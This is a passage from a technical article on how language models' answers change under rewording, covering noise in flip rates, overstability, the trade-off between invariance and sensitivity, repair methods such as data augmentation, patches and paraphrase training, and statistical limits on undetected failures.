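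The same study provides the best evidence that some sensitivity is real. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and 27% of the questions received both right and wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. Rigid grading can't explain these changes, because people did the grading. Hua and colleagues take the other 73% of questions, where the answers were either all right or all wrong, as a sign that the template hardly matters.

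The 48% comes from the small Gemma 2 model, which probably guessed on many of those questions. Twelve templates also give an answer more chances to change than a single rewording does. Still, the results fit those of Faghih and colleagues, who found stable averages but many changes on individual questions. Better grading removes most of the large swings in overall accuracy, but some individual answers still change.

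### Answers that would have changed anyway

Random variation alone can produce many flips. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly in 80% of runs. A tester asks every question once and keeps the 80 or so that the model got right. If the tester asks those again in exactly the same words, the model will get about 16 of them wrong, an apparent flip rate of 20%.

Turning off the randomness makes outputs more consistent, but not always identical. Bagal and colleagues cite studies in which identical requests led to different outputs under greedy decoding, and even with hosted models that should have been deterministic. Yagubyan suggests that the cause may be how a provider groups requests and rounds numbers.

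The remedy is to run both versions several times. Suppose a model is right in 9 of 10 runs with the original wording and in 7 of 10 with the new one. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can pool the 20 results and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten. The groups will differ by at least two right answers in 58% of the splits, so the result is no evidence of a wording effect. If the model is right in 90 of 100 runs with one wording and 70 of 100 with the other, fewer than one random split in a thousand produces a gap that large.

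With only two runs per wording, a tester can't settle the matter for a single question but can still estimate the effect over many questions, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did. Suppose the model's true rates of right answers are 90% and 70%, and the tester records only whether each answer is right:

- One run of each wording gives different results in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of cases.
- Two runs of the first wording differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.
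- Two runs of the second wording differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases.

The average disagreement between identical prompts is 30%, so rewording adds only 4 points. A tester who ran each version once and reported that 34% of answers changed would be reporting mostly noise. But the 4 points aren't the loss of accuracy either, which is 20 points. In general, the extra disagreement is

½ · Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²,

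where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k under the two wordings. Squaring makes a moderate difference look small.

Noise can also hide a wording effect. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 directly to judge whether statements were true, it gave the same verdict every time they repeated a prompt and in 95.6% of cases when they reworded it. When they ran it inside an agent program that sent items in batches, agreement fell to 91.0% for repeated prompts and 90.0% for reworded ones. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of wording, shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0 even though the model had become less reliable. For this reason, they don't interpret a result if the model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

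A tester who wants to attribute a failure to one kind of edit also needs to compare that edit with an ordinary paraphrase. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this comparison on medical prompts and finds that some edits had effects larger than random variation but no larger than those of a paraphrase. If a model gives different advice after a tester changes a patient's name, the tester should check whether a harmless rewording changes the advice just as often before concluding that the model is biased.

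### Inputs chosen because models fail on them

Even real failures may be poor evidence of how often users will encounter them. Tran chose the twelve ARC-Challenge examples because the answers flipped, and *Humanity's First Exam* similarly includes only prompts that an earlier model had failed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where the judges compared closely matched answers, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that question. Yagubyan acknowledges that judges would probably be more consistent if one answer were clearly better.

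Automated searches select for failures even more strongly, since they count an input as a failure if any one of many edits makes the model fail. Suppose each rewording of a question has an independent 1% chance of making the model fail. A search that tries 32 rewordings will find a failure for 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28% of questions, and one that tries 256 will find a failure for 92%. In both cases, a user who phrases the question once has a 1% chance of triggering the bug.

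### Answers that are wrong every time

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question passes every invariance test. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied a closely related problem, in which a model repeats the same mistake each time it gets the same question. They counted an error as consistent if 15 random runs and one greedy run all gave the same wrong answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about the same number of consistent errors or slightly more.

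Consistent errors are a problem for tools that use disagreement between runs as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues measured how often such a tool rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 50%. The tool scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied between runs, but only 36% to 54% on consistent ones. The researchers didn't reword the questions, which might have exposed some of the consistent errors.

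Another option is to ask a different model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same errors consistently. A second model can catch many mistakes that the first one repeats, though two models that agree can still both be wrong.

### Answers that ignore a change in meaning

Overstability also looks like good behaviour in a consistency test. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) exposed it in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by deleting words from a question one at a time. They always removed the word that least affected the model's prediction, and stopped before its answer changed. They reduced one question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did". The model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

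On SQuAD, the shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. The model's answers stayed the same, but people's F1 score fell from 81 to 32. In one example, the first word removed was "Broncos", from a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The model's confidence did not change, even though the paragraph described two teams' practice grounds and the question no longer had a definite answer.

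It's unclear how a model should respond to a question like "did", especially if it can't decline to answer. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for complete questions that the paragraph couldn't answer. They used a BERT model trained to flag unanswerable questions. When they asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after the Spanish attack, it answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. It gave the same answer with 99% confidence when they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question.

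Their program replaced either names or other words in a question, and counted a success only if the model became more confident in its old answer. When it replaced other words, it succeeded on more than 60% of questions after a small search and on 95% after a large one. The researchers then inspected 100 successful edits of each kind. They judged that 84% of the name changes called for a different answer or none, but only 51% of the other word changes did. Some of the remaining edits turned the question into nonsense, and others kept its meaning, such as changing "annual" to "every year". Even if we halve the 95% to allow for the invalid edits, this model ignored an important change in nearly half of the questions.

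Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* how to check whether a model's decisions change when the facts do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scenes in which a person or animal was in little danger and an object was about to be damaged. In one, a girl was playing in ankle-deep water and a camera had fallen in, and the model chose to deal with the girl first. Over 285 such prompts, it put the person or animal first in 31% of its responses, while none of the four human raters ever did. It switched between the two choices on only 8% of the prompts, so repeating a prompt would rarely have drawn attention to this preference.

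Li and colleagues don't claim that either choice is morally right. To find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol was ignoring the physical risks, they changed the facts. In one version, a cat was falling from a high balcony and a cup was falling into a padded box. In another, a rubber ball replaced the cat and the cup was about to hit a tiled floor. In every scene of both kinds, the model chose whichever side faced the greater damage. So it could respond to the risks, but it often gave them less weight when a person or animal was involved.

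### How reducing sensitivity can cause overstability

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why fixing one fault can worsen the other. Its argument is about image classifiers, which developers often train to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of the original.

Let x be a picture of a handwritten 3. Let x₁ be the same 3 moved slightly to one side, and let x₂ be a 5 that someone has made by changing a few pixels of x. Moving the digit changes many pixels, so a measure that counts changed pixels gives

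dist(x, x₂) < dist(x, x₁).

Any ε large enough to include x₁ also includes x₂, so the developer would be training the model to call a 5 a 3. If the developer chooses an ε small enough to exclude x₂, the model may still be oversensitive to the harmless shift, because x₁ is excluded too.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the right distance measure is as hard as the original task of classifying the images. The right measure would always put images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, so anyone who had it could classify every image by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

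Researchers tested the argument on a model with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of a set of handwritten digits, the model was guaranteed to give the correct original label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a program to alter 100 digits within this limit and asked people what they now saw. The model kept the original label for 96% of the images, but its label matched people's answers for only 63%. For 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it matched people's answers for 12%. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes that turn one digit into another.

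Distances between texts have the same weakness. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from a model that detects duplicate questions. One question in a duplicate pair asked about the difference between analog and digital systems. Changing "digital" to "digitized" made the model wrongly label the pair as not duplicates. Changing "difference" to "sameness" meant the questions were no longer duplicates, but the model still labeled them as duplicates.

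To see whether the trade-off occurs in training, Chen and colleagues taught BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared ordinary training with three methods meant to make the model more robust. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms during training, and A2T trains on edits that fool the model. BAT, their own method, teaches the model to treat a sentence as close to its synonym version and far from its antonym version. The table gives the share of inputs on which a search could find each fault.

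| Training method | Synonym wrongly changes the answer | Antonym wrongly leaves the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BAT (better version) | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER greatly reduced oversensitivity but made overstability somewhat worse. In a second model, RoBERTa, the antonym failures rose further, from 56% to 67%. BERT's held-out accuracy stayed close to 84% with all four methods, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed both the improvement and the harm.

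The synonym lists may be partly to blame. One published example changes "have continued to operate" to "have incessant to operate", the kind of bad edit that Morris and colleagues had criticised. A model that learns to ignore such edits may also learn to ignore real changes of meaning.

The A2T results show that reducing oversensitivity doesn't always increase overstability, and BAT reduced both. But BAT left more than twice as many synonym failures as SAFER, so a developer choosing between them would have to decide which fault does more harm in the product.

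## Repair experiments and what they leave unfixed

After finding bugs in 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tried to fix them. They used the 4 replacement rules for visual questions and the 16 for film reviews that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted. They applied these rules to the training data, added the altered copies to the originals and retrained both models, a method called data augmentation. To test the repair, they applied the same rules to held-out inputs that the model had answered correctly. A model without the bugs would make no errors.

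| Model | Errors on rule-altered inputs | Errors on ordinary held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual questions, before | 12.6% | 44.4% |
| Visual questions, after | 1.4% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews, before | 12.6% | 22.1% |
| Film reviews, after | 3.4% | 21.3% |

The changes on ordinary inputs are no larger than those that come from retraining with a different random starting point.

The repair worked for the wordings it targeted. The test sentences were new to the models, so the models hadn't just memorised the altered copies. But the same rules produced both the extra training data and the test, so the 1.4% error rate doesn't show whether a model that now handles "Which color is the jet?" would still fail on "Tell me the jet's color". Jia and Liang had already found that such a repair can be narrow, when their retrained model lost most of its improvement after a small change to the test.

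Ordinary accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, since the held-out visual questions included none that began with "Which".

### Holding out whole kinds of test

A stricter experiment leaves some kinds of test out of the repair and then checks the model on them. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) did this with HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short texts for testing hate speech detectors. The texts cover 29 functionalities in 11 classes. The negation class, for example, includes harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die.

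They trained BERT models on one of two collections of labelled tweets, then trained them further on part of the suite. They repeated this second step, each time leaving out one functionality, one class or one of the seven targeted groups, such as women or Muslims.

Accuracy rose significantly on functionalities and groups that the models hadn't seen in the suite. The gain was larger for unseen groups, probably because the suite uses the same sentence templates for every group, so only the name of the group was new. Accuracy on unseen classes fell slightly, but the drop was small enough to be chance. So the models had learned something that helped on closely related tests, but there was no sign that it helped on different ones.

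After the repair, the models did significantly worse on ordinary tweets. One tweet, written with a space between all its letters, asked for a scholarship. The model gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before the repair and 1% afterwards. In HateCheck, texts with odd spacing are always hateful, because the suite's designers wanted to catch people who disguise hate speech that way. The model had learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. An invariance test that added spaces to harmless tweets would have caught this, but HateCheck has no such test.

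Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, extended the approach to three other tasks with a method called BELUGA, using the CheckList suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Like any test suites, these have gaps. The sentiment suite, for example, checks that changing a person's name leaves the answer the same, but doesn't check this for an organisation's name. Nobody can test a model on functionalities that nobody has thought of, so BELUGA leaves some known functionalities out of training and uses them as a stand-in for the unknown ones.

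BELUGA scores a model by combining its pass rate on the suite, P, with its accuracy on ordinary held-out data, A:

G = 2PA / (P + A).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. The next table gives the scores for duplicate questions. The model trained first on ordinary data, then on a mixture of ordinary data and the suite. The last column estimates the pass rate for each score, assuming ordinary accuracy stayed at about 91% to 92%.

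| What the tests cover | G | Implied pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole suite, before training on it | 74.70 | 63% |
| New examples of functionalities seen in training | 94.25 | 97% |
| Functionalities left out of training | 79.16 | 70% |
| Whole classes left out of training | 75.89 | 65% |

A developer who tested only the functionalities used in the repair would see the pass rate rise by about 34 points. The pass rate rose by only about 6 points on a functionality that the repair left out, and by between 1 and 2 points when it left out a whole class of functionalities.

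The other tasks gave different results. G on unseen classes rose from 72.94 to 80.35 for sentiment but fell from 67.58 to 63.54 for reading comprehension, where the repair made the model worse at kinds of test it hadn't been trained on.

Training on one functionality can also damage a closely related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are the same question, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. The suite uses nearly identical templates for both pairs. A model trained only on the dating pairs can learn that swapping two names never matters, and will then wrongly mark the lying pairs as duplicates. The repair for oversensitivity then causes overstability, as it did when developers trained models to ignore synonyms.

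### When a model passes by giving useless answers

The most extreme result in BELUGA came from reading comprehension. After ordinary training on SQuAD, the model's answer matched the correct one exactly for 84.58% of held-out questions. After Luz de Araujo and Roth trained it further on the CheckList suite alone, this figure fell to 3.82%, though the model still passed most of the suite's tests.

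A model can pass every invariance test by always giving the same answer. Some of the models nearly did this, answering with the first word of the paragraph, a full stop or nothing.

The training formula for invariance tests makes this possible. For an original input with answer probabilities y₀ and a perturbed version with probabilities y₁, training tries to reduce

−Σₖ y₀(k) · log y₁(k),

where k runs over the possible answers. The correct answer doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gives them 60% and 40% under both wordings. It is perfectly consistent, but the loss is still 0.67. If it gives a full stop 99% under both wordings, the loss falls to 0.06. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more certain of the same answer, whether or not that answer is any good.

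The suite also contained tests with known answers, which should have prevented this, but they came from simple templates that the models, in effect, learned to recognise. The models answered these tests almost perfectly while giving useless answers to invariance tests and ordinary questions.

The combined score is a harmonic mean, so it is low when either of its components is low. A pass rate of about 90% and an accuracy of 3.82% give a combined score of only 7.3%, while their ordinary average is 47%.

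Mixing ordinary data into the training prevented the collapse. Exact-match accuracy was 85.45% when the model trained on SQuAD and the suite together from the start, and 83.41% when it trained on SQuAD first and then on the mixture. Luz de Araujo and Roth still advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods, because the improvement on unseen kinds of test is unreliable.

A more recent experiment had the same problem. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) worked on MedGemma-4B, a small Google model that answers questions about medical images. In one case, the model gave a confident "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" and a slight "no" to "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions are about fluid around the lungs. When they trained it only to give matching answers to paraphrases,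 it learned to say "Yes" to everything.

They then added a second term to the training formula that rewarded correct answers. On 158 chest X-ray questions, the share whose answer changed when the question was reworded fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. On a Spanish X-ray collection that they hadn't used in training, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. So part of the gain carried over to different hospitals and images, though the test still used yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays.

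Their experiment also shows that finding the cause of a bug doesn't necessarily reveal the best place to fix it. They had traced some of the sensitivity to a feature in the model's layer 17, so they retrained layers 15 to 19, but retraining layers 0 to 10 stabilised the model's confidence slightly more.

### Patches that change the input or override the answer

Retraining is slow, and it can change behaviour that was fine before. For a simple spelling bug, a developer could instead replace "colour" with "color" before the text reaches the model. This is a pattern patch, a hand-written rule that searches for certain characters and either rewrites them or sets the answer directly.

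To undo the contraction bug, a developer might replace "What's" with "What is". This works for "What's the NASUWT?" but turns "What's been cut?" into "What is been cut?". The rule that caused the failures turned both "What is" and "What has" into "What's", so a program can't reverse it without looking at the rest of the sentence.

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, proposed letting developers write rules in ordinary English, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Their system has one component that estimates the probability g(x, c) that the rule's condition c is true of the input x. Another component, I(x, q), produces a new prediction from the input and the rule's consequence q. The final prediction is

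g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x),

where f(x) is the original model's prediction. If the condition clearly doesn't apply, g is close to 0 and the prediction hardly changes. If there are several patches, the system uses the one with the highest g.

The researchers tested this on a sentiment classifier built on T5, an older Google model. One test used restaurant reviews with slang such as "bomb" and "dope". A small control test used the same words literally, as in a report that police had found a bomb at a restaurant. A third test used reviews that mention stars. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

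| Repair | Slang | Same words used literally | Reviews mentioning stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 100.0 | 93.1 |
| Pattern patches | 91.9 | 88.1 | 92.7 |
| Patch text added to the input | 85.2 | 70.1 | 90.8 |
| Natural-language patches | 93.2 | 100.0 | 94.5 |

The pattern patches helped with slang but caused errors on some literal uses. They also marked a review as negative because it contained "1 star", although the reviewer planned to "deduct 1 star for the service" and found everything else excellent. The natural-language patches avoided both problems.

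Simply putting the patch text in front of the input made the model worse on all three tests. Current chat models follow written instructions far better than T5 did, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of adding a correction to a modern model's instructions. The control test is still useful for such corrections because it checks similar-looking inputs that the correction should not affect.

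Patches can also save labelling work. Retraining took more than 100 labelled examples to match them on the star reviews and on a separate task of recognising married couples. On the slang reviews, 16 examples were enough, but accuracy on literal uses fell as the model trained on more examples.

Each patch fixes an error that someone has already found, and Murty and colleagues wrote theirs after looking at 10 to 20 of the model's mistakes. They expect the system to handle entirely new types of patch poorly, such as one that requires counting. The system also checks every patch against every input, so a large collection would slow it down. These experiments mostly repaired gaps in the model's knowledge rather than oversensitivity, and no collection of patches could cover every harmless rewording.

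### Asking in several wordings and combining the answers

Another option is to leave the model unchanged, ask it the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a 2022 method of this kind, Ask Me Anything, which rewrites each input as several questions and combines the answers. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses a related method for comparison, in which the model writes several draft answers and then chooses one.

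Voting across wordings strengthens whatever answer the model usually gives, so it works well when most wordings lead to the right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each wording has an independent 80% chance of getting the right one. A majority of five wordings will then be right 94% of the time. But if each wording has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single wording.

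These effects can cancel out, as they did when Faghih and colleagues scored GPT-4.1 by its most common mark across wordings and found that its accuracy hardly changed. Users of such a system would get more consistent answers, but the answers would be no more accurate overall.

Voting over five wordings also takes about five times as much computation per question as asking once. Sadrieh points out that the model doesn't change, so the sensitivity returns as soon as a developer removes the extra step. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports that in an earlier comparison, repairs applied while the model is in use generally did worse than retraining.

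### Training language models on many wordings

Sadrieh compared several ways of retraining language models to cope with different prompts. The four models, from the Llama and Qwen families, had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets with several human-written versions of each instruction, then tested them on 11 datasets with new tasks and new wordings. This is a much harder test than the one in the 2018 repair.

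The simplest method is to train on many paraphrases of each instruction in random order. This gave the highest average score on three of the four models. Adding more paraphrases helped, though each one helped less than the last. Picking one especially good wording could not replace this method, because the best wording differed between models. But the method didn't reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent.

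A consistency penalty is meant to deal with this directly. The training formula becomes

(ordinary training loss) + λ · (average difference between the answer probabilities under each pair of wordings),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the Llama models, this made answer probabilities very similar across wordings for tasks in the training data, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. The larger Llama model still scored best overall with this method, while both Qwen models did worse than after training on a single wording. The penalty in the X-ray experiment carried over better, perhaps because the new questions were so much like the old ones.

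Sadrieh also tested a method that pulls together the model's internal representations of differently worded versions of the same question. Liu and Chu had reduced sensitivity by forcing such representations to be identical. In its standard form, Sadrieh's method brought the representations together only when the correct answer was attached to the prompt. Sadrieh then changed it to work on the prompt alone, and in the two smallest models the representations became much more similar across wordings. But consistency didn't improve, and the small Qwen model's score dropped by 4.4 points.

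Merging gradients worked better on small models. During training, a gradient shows how much to change each parameter, and in which direction, to reduce the error. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each wording of the same examples and found that, for 57% of the parameters in a small Llama model, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size.

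One of Sadrieh's two merging methods first discards the smallest fifth of the values in each gradient. For each parameter, it then finds the sign with the larger total and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.33, while the merged value is (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5. The other method discards values at random instead of by size.

Merging roughly halved the variance within questions on the two small models, even though the tasks and wordings were new. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh had retrained with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This is probably because LoRA's updates for different wordings don't line up parameter by parameter, so merging them this way doesn't work. Since the larger models differed from the small ones in both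 size and training method, the experiment can't show whether merging would help a large model with all its parameters retrained.

Measured consistency can also improve when the model's answers get worse. The variance measure includes only questions that the model answers correctly under at least one wording, so if retraining turns a question the model sometimes got right into one it always gets wrong, that question drops out of the average. Sadrieh checked six especially unstable questions by hand. Merging made the answer the same under every wording for four of them, but at least one of those four answers was wrong.

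After all of this, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst wordings was still 34% to 57% of its average score. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), which compares the same kinds of training, reports that a gap of 40% to 57% remained with every method. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since Sadrieh measured how closely the model's text matched a reference answer, and the gap shrank when the models only had to rank the possible answers. But the models generally answered in the expected format in the outputs Sadrieh read, so scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

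Fixing the few worst wordings wouldn't eliminate the differences between answers either. A phrasing that failed on one question worked on another, and on average this combination of wording and question accounted for 54% of the variation Sadrieh measured for individual questions.

### Training on paraphrases that cause failures

Random paraphrases may rarely cause a model to make errors, so in *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write paraphrases that do. They rewarded it for paraphrases that differed from one another and made a question-answering model give a wrong answer. The reward was zero if an LLM judge classified a paraphrase as changing the meaning.

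They used these paraphrases to retrain Qwen3-8B on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. They then tested it with up to eight paraphrases per question, on new questions from that set and on PopQA, a set of factual questions they hadn't used for training.

| Measure | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right under every paraphrase | 6.08% | 16.93% | 3.79% | 8.06% |
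| Right under at least one paraphrase | 38.33% | 35.44% | 24.32% | 23.03% |

The model became much more consistent, and some of the improvement carried over to PopQA. The improvement also held when other language models wrote the test paraphrases. On paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3, the share of SimpleQuestions items that the model answered correctly every time rose from 5.72% to 18.33%. This is better evidence than the 2018 experiment, which used the same rules to produce the training data and the test.

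The second row shows that the number of questions the model could answer correctly under at least one paraphrase fell after retraining. Some of the lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but others may have reflected knowledge that the model could previously reach through only one phrasing.

Many oversensitivity bugs remained after retraining. The second row minus the first gives the share of questions that the model answered correctly under some paraphrases and wrongly under others. That share fell from 32% to 19% on SimpleQuestions and from 21% to 15% on PopQA. Yu and colleagues describe the retraining as preliminary. They compared the retrained model with the original but not with a model trained on ordinary paraphrases, so it isn't clear how much the difficult paraphrases contributed.

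The researchers didn't try the repair on a leading commercial model, but they did test their paraphrases on one, GPT-5. They reworded SimpleQuestions items that it had answered correctly, and it got 9.9% wrong when given one paraphrase of each. When given five paraphrases of each, it got at least one wrong for 26% of the questions.

### What stays undetected after a rule-based fix

Suppose a developer repairs a model as Ribeiro and colleagues did and then retests it with the same rules. Even if the errors almost disappear, the retest can miss all of the following:

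- Failures on kinds of rewording that the rules don't cover. In BELUGA, training raised the pass rate for duplicate questions by about 34 points on functionalities it included, but by less than 2 on classes it left out.
- New bugs that the repair has introduced. The hate-speech model passed HateCheck easily but flagged a harmless request for a scholarship because of its spacing.
- Overstability. A model that has learned to ignore the order of names in questions about dating may also ignore it in questions about lying.
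- Answers that are consistent but wrong. MedGemma-4B gave the same answer to every paraphrase after it had learned to say "Yes" to everything, so a test that counted only changed answers would have found no bugs.
- Correct answers that the model has lost. Qwen3-8B became more consistent on SimpleQuestions, but the share of questions it could answer under at least one paraphrase fell from 38% to 35%.
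- Wordings that fail only on certain questions. More than half of the variation in Sadrieh's experiment was of this kind, so a rule can pass on every question in the retest and still cause an error on the next one.

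## What mathematics says about a model that passed its tests

Suppose a developer fixes every known bug, runs a fresh set of tests and sees no failures. The model may still have bugs, but the developer can use probability theory to calculate a plausible upper limit on how often they occur.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Let p be the unknown share of real queries on which the model fails. If a tester draws n queries independently from the deployment distribution, the chance that the model passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a clean result would take a lot of luck. The tester can therefore rule out every value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

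(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to 0.15%.

A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean a million failures in a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To show by the rule of three that a model fails at most once in a billion queries, a tester would need three billion tests without a failure. If the true rate is one in a million, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of including a failure, but a billion queries will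 produce about 1,000 failures.

The 0.1% is an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower or zero. It is also an average, so the model could fail every time on a phrase that occurs in one query in a thousand.

### When the tests don't match real use

The calculation no longer holds if the tests come from a different mix of queries. Suppose a share w of real queries belongs to kinds that never appear in the tests. Clean tests then limit the failure rate only for the other queries, and the overall limit becomes

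p ≤ (1 − w) · 3/n + w,

because the model might fail on every query of the missing kinds. With w = 5% and n = 3,000, the limit is 5.1% instead of 0.1%, and no number of extra tests from the same source can bring it below 5%. The model probably handles most of the missing queries well, but the tests provide no evidence of that. Replaying recent real conversations can make w much smaller, though people will always ask some things they haven't asked before.

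The tests must also be independent. With one CheckList template, a tester can easily write 200 sentences that differ only in a few words. If the model tends to pass or fail all 200 together, 3,000 sentences from 15 templates provide little more evidence than 15 independent tests, and passing 15 tests only rules out failure rates above 18%. Repeating a prompt also adds little evidence if the model always solves it or always fails it, as the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* nearly always did.

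The grader also has to notice failures. A grader that misses half of them doubles the limit, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Estimating the kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Testers more often find several kinds of failure, some many times and some only once, and want to know what they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this problem to that of an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species the sample has missed. One answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War:

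chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in n tests. If 12 kinds of bug each appeared once in 10,000 tests, the next input will show a new kind with a probability of about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

To see why this works, suppose that kind i occurs in a share pᵢ of all inputs. For the next input to reveal it, all n tests must have missed it, so the chance is

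pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The chance that kind i appeared exactly once in the n tests is

n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing the second expression by n gives almost exactly the first. Summing over all kinds then gives the estimate, and the tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

Suppose the 10,000 tests produced 60 failures of 20 kinds, including the 12 that appeared once. If the developer repairs all 20 kinds without causing new bugs, the failure rate drops from about 0.6% to about 0.12%, which is still about 1.2 million failures in a billion queries. The actual rate may be higher, since repairs can cause new bugs, as the repair to the hate-speech detector did. The estimate is rough, because another 10,000 tests might easily turn up 8 or 16 kinds that appear only once.

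The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as one kind of failure. One tester may count all failures caused by contractions as one kind, while another counts "What's", "Where's" and "Who's" separately. The second tester will probably see more kinds only once, and so get a higher estimate from the same failures. Both estimates can be right, because the first tester wouldn't count a failure on "Who's" as new.

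Ordinary software has a more natural unit to count, the path an input takes through the code. Böhme counted these paths when he tested libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library, with AFL, a program that generates huge numbers of random inputs and looks for crashes.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
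| Paths taken by exactly two inputs | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 78% | 98% |

AFL found no crashes, and Böhme's kinds distinguish crashing from non-crashing inputs, so any crash would count as a new kind. The chance of a new kind is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash, which makes the method useful even when every test has passed. Language models have no obvious equivalent of a path, because every input goes through much the same series of layers. A tester who counts only kinds of failure, and has found none, gets an estimate of zero and has to go back to the rule of three.

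The last row of the table uses a related formula, which estimates the number of paths still to be found as

f₁² / (2 · f₂),

where f₂ is the number of paths taken by exactly two inputs. After 12 hours this gives 447² / 140, or about 1,430 missing paths, in addition to the 4,944 that AFL had found. The estimated total was therefore about 6,370. After 24 hours it had fallen to about 5,200, yet AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The formula was useful for deciding whether to continue, but it was too high at first and then too low.

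Good-Turing estimates can also be wrong in either direction. AFL favours inputs similar to those that have led to new paths, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates are far too low for tools that adapt like this. An engineer who relied on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. AdaTest is adaptive too, so the simple formula is unsuitable for its results.

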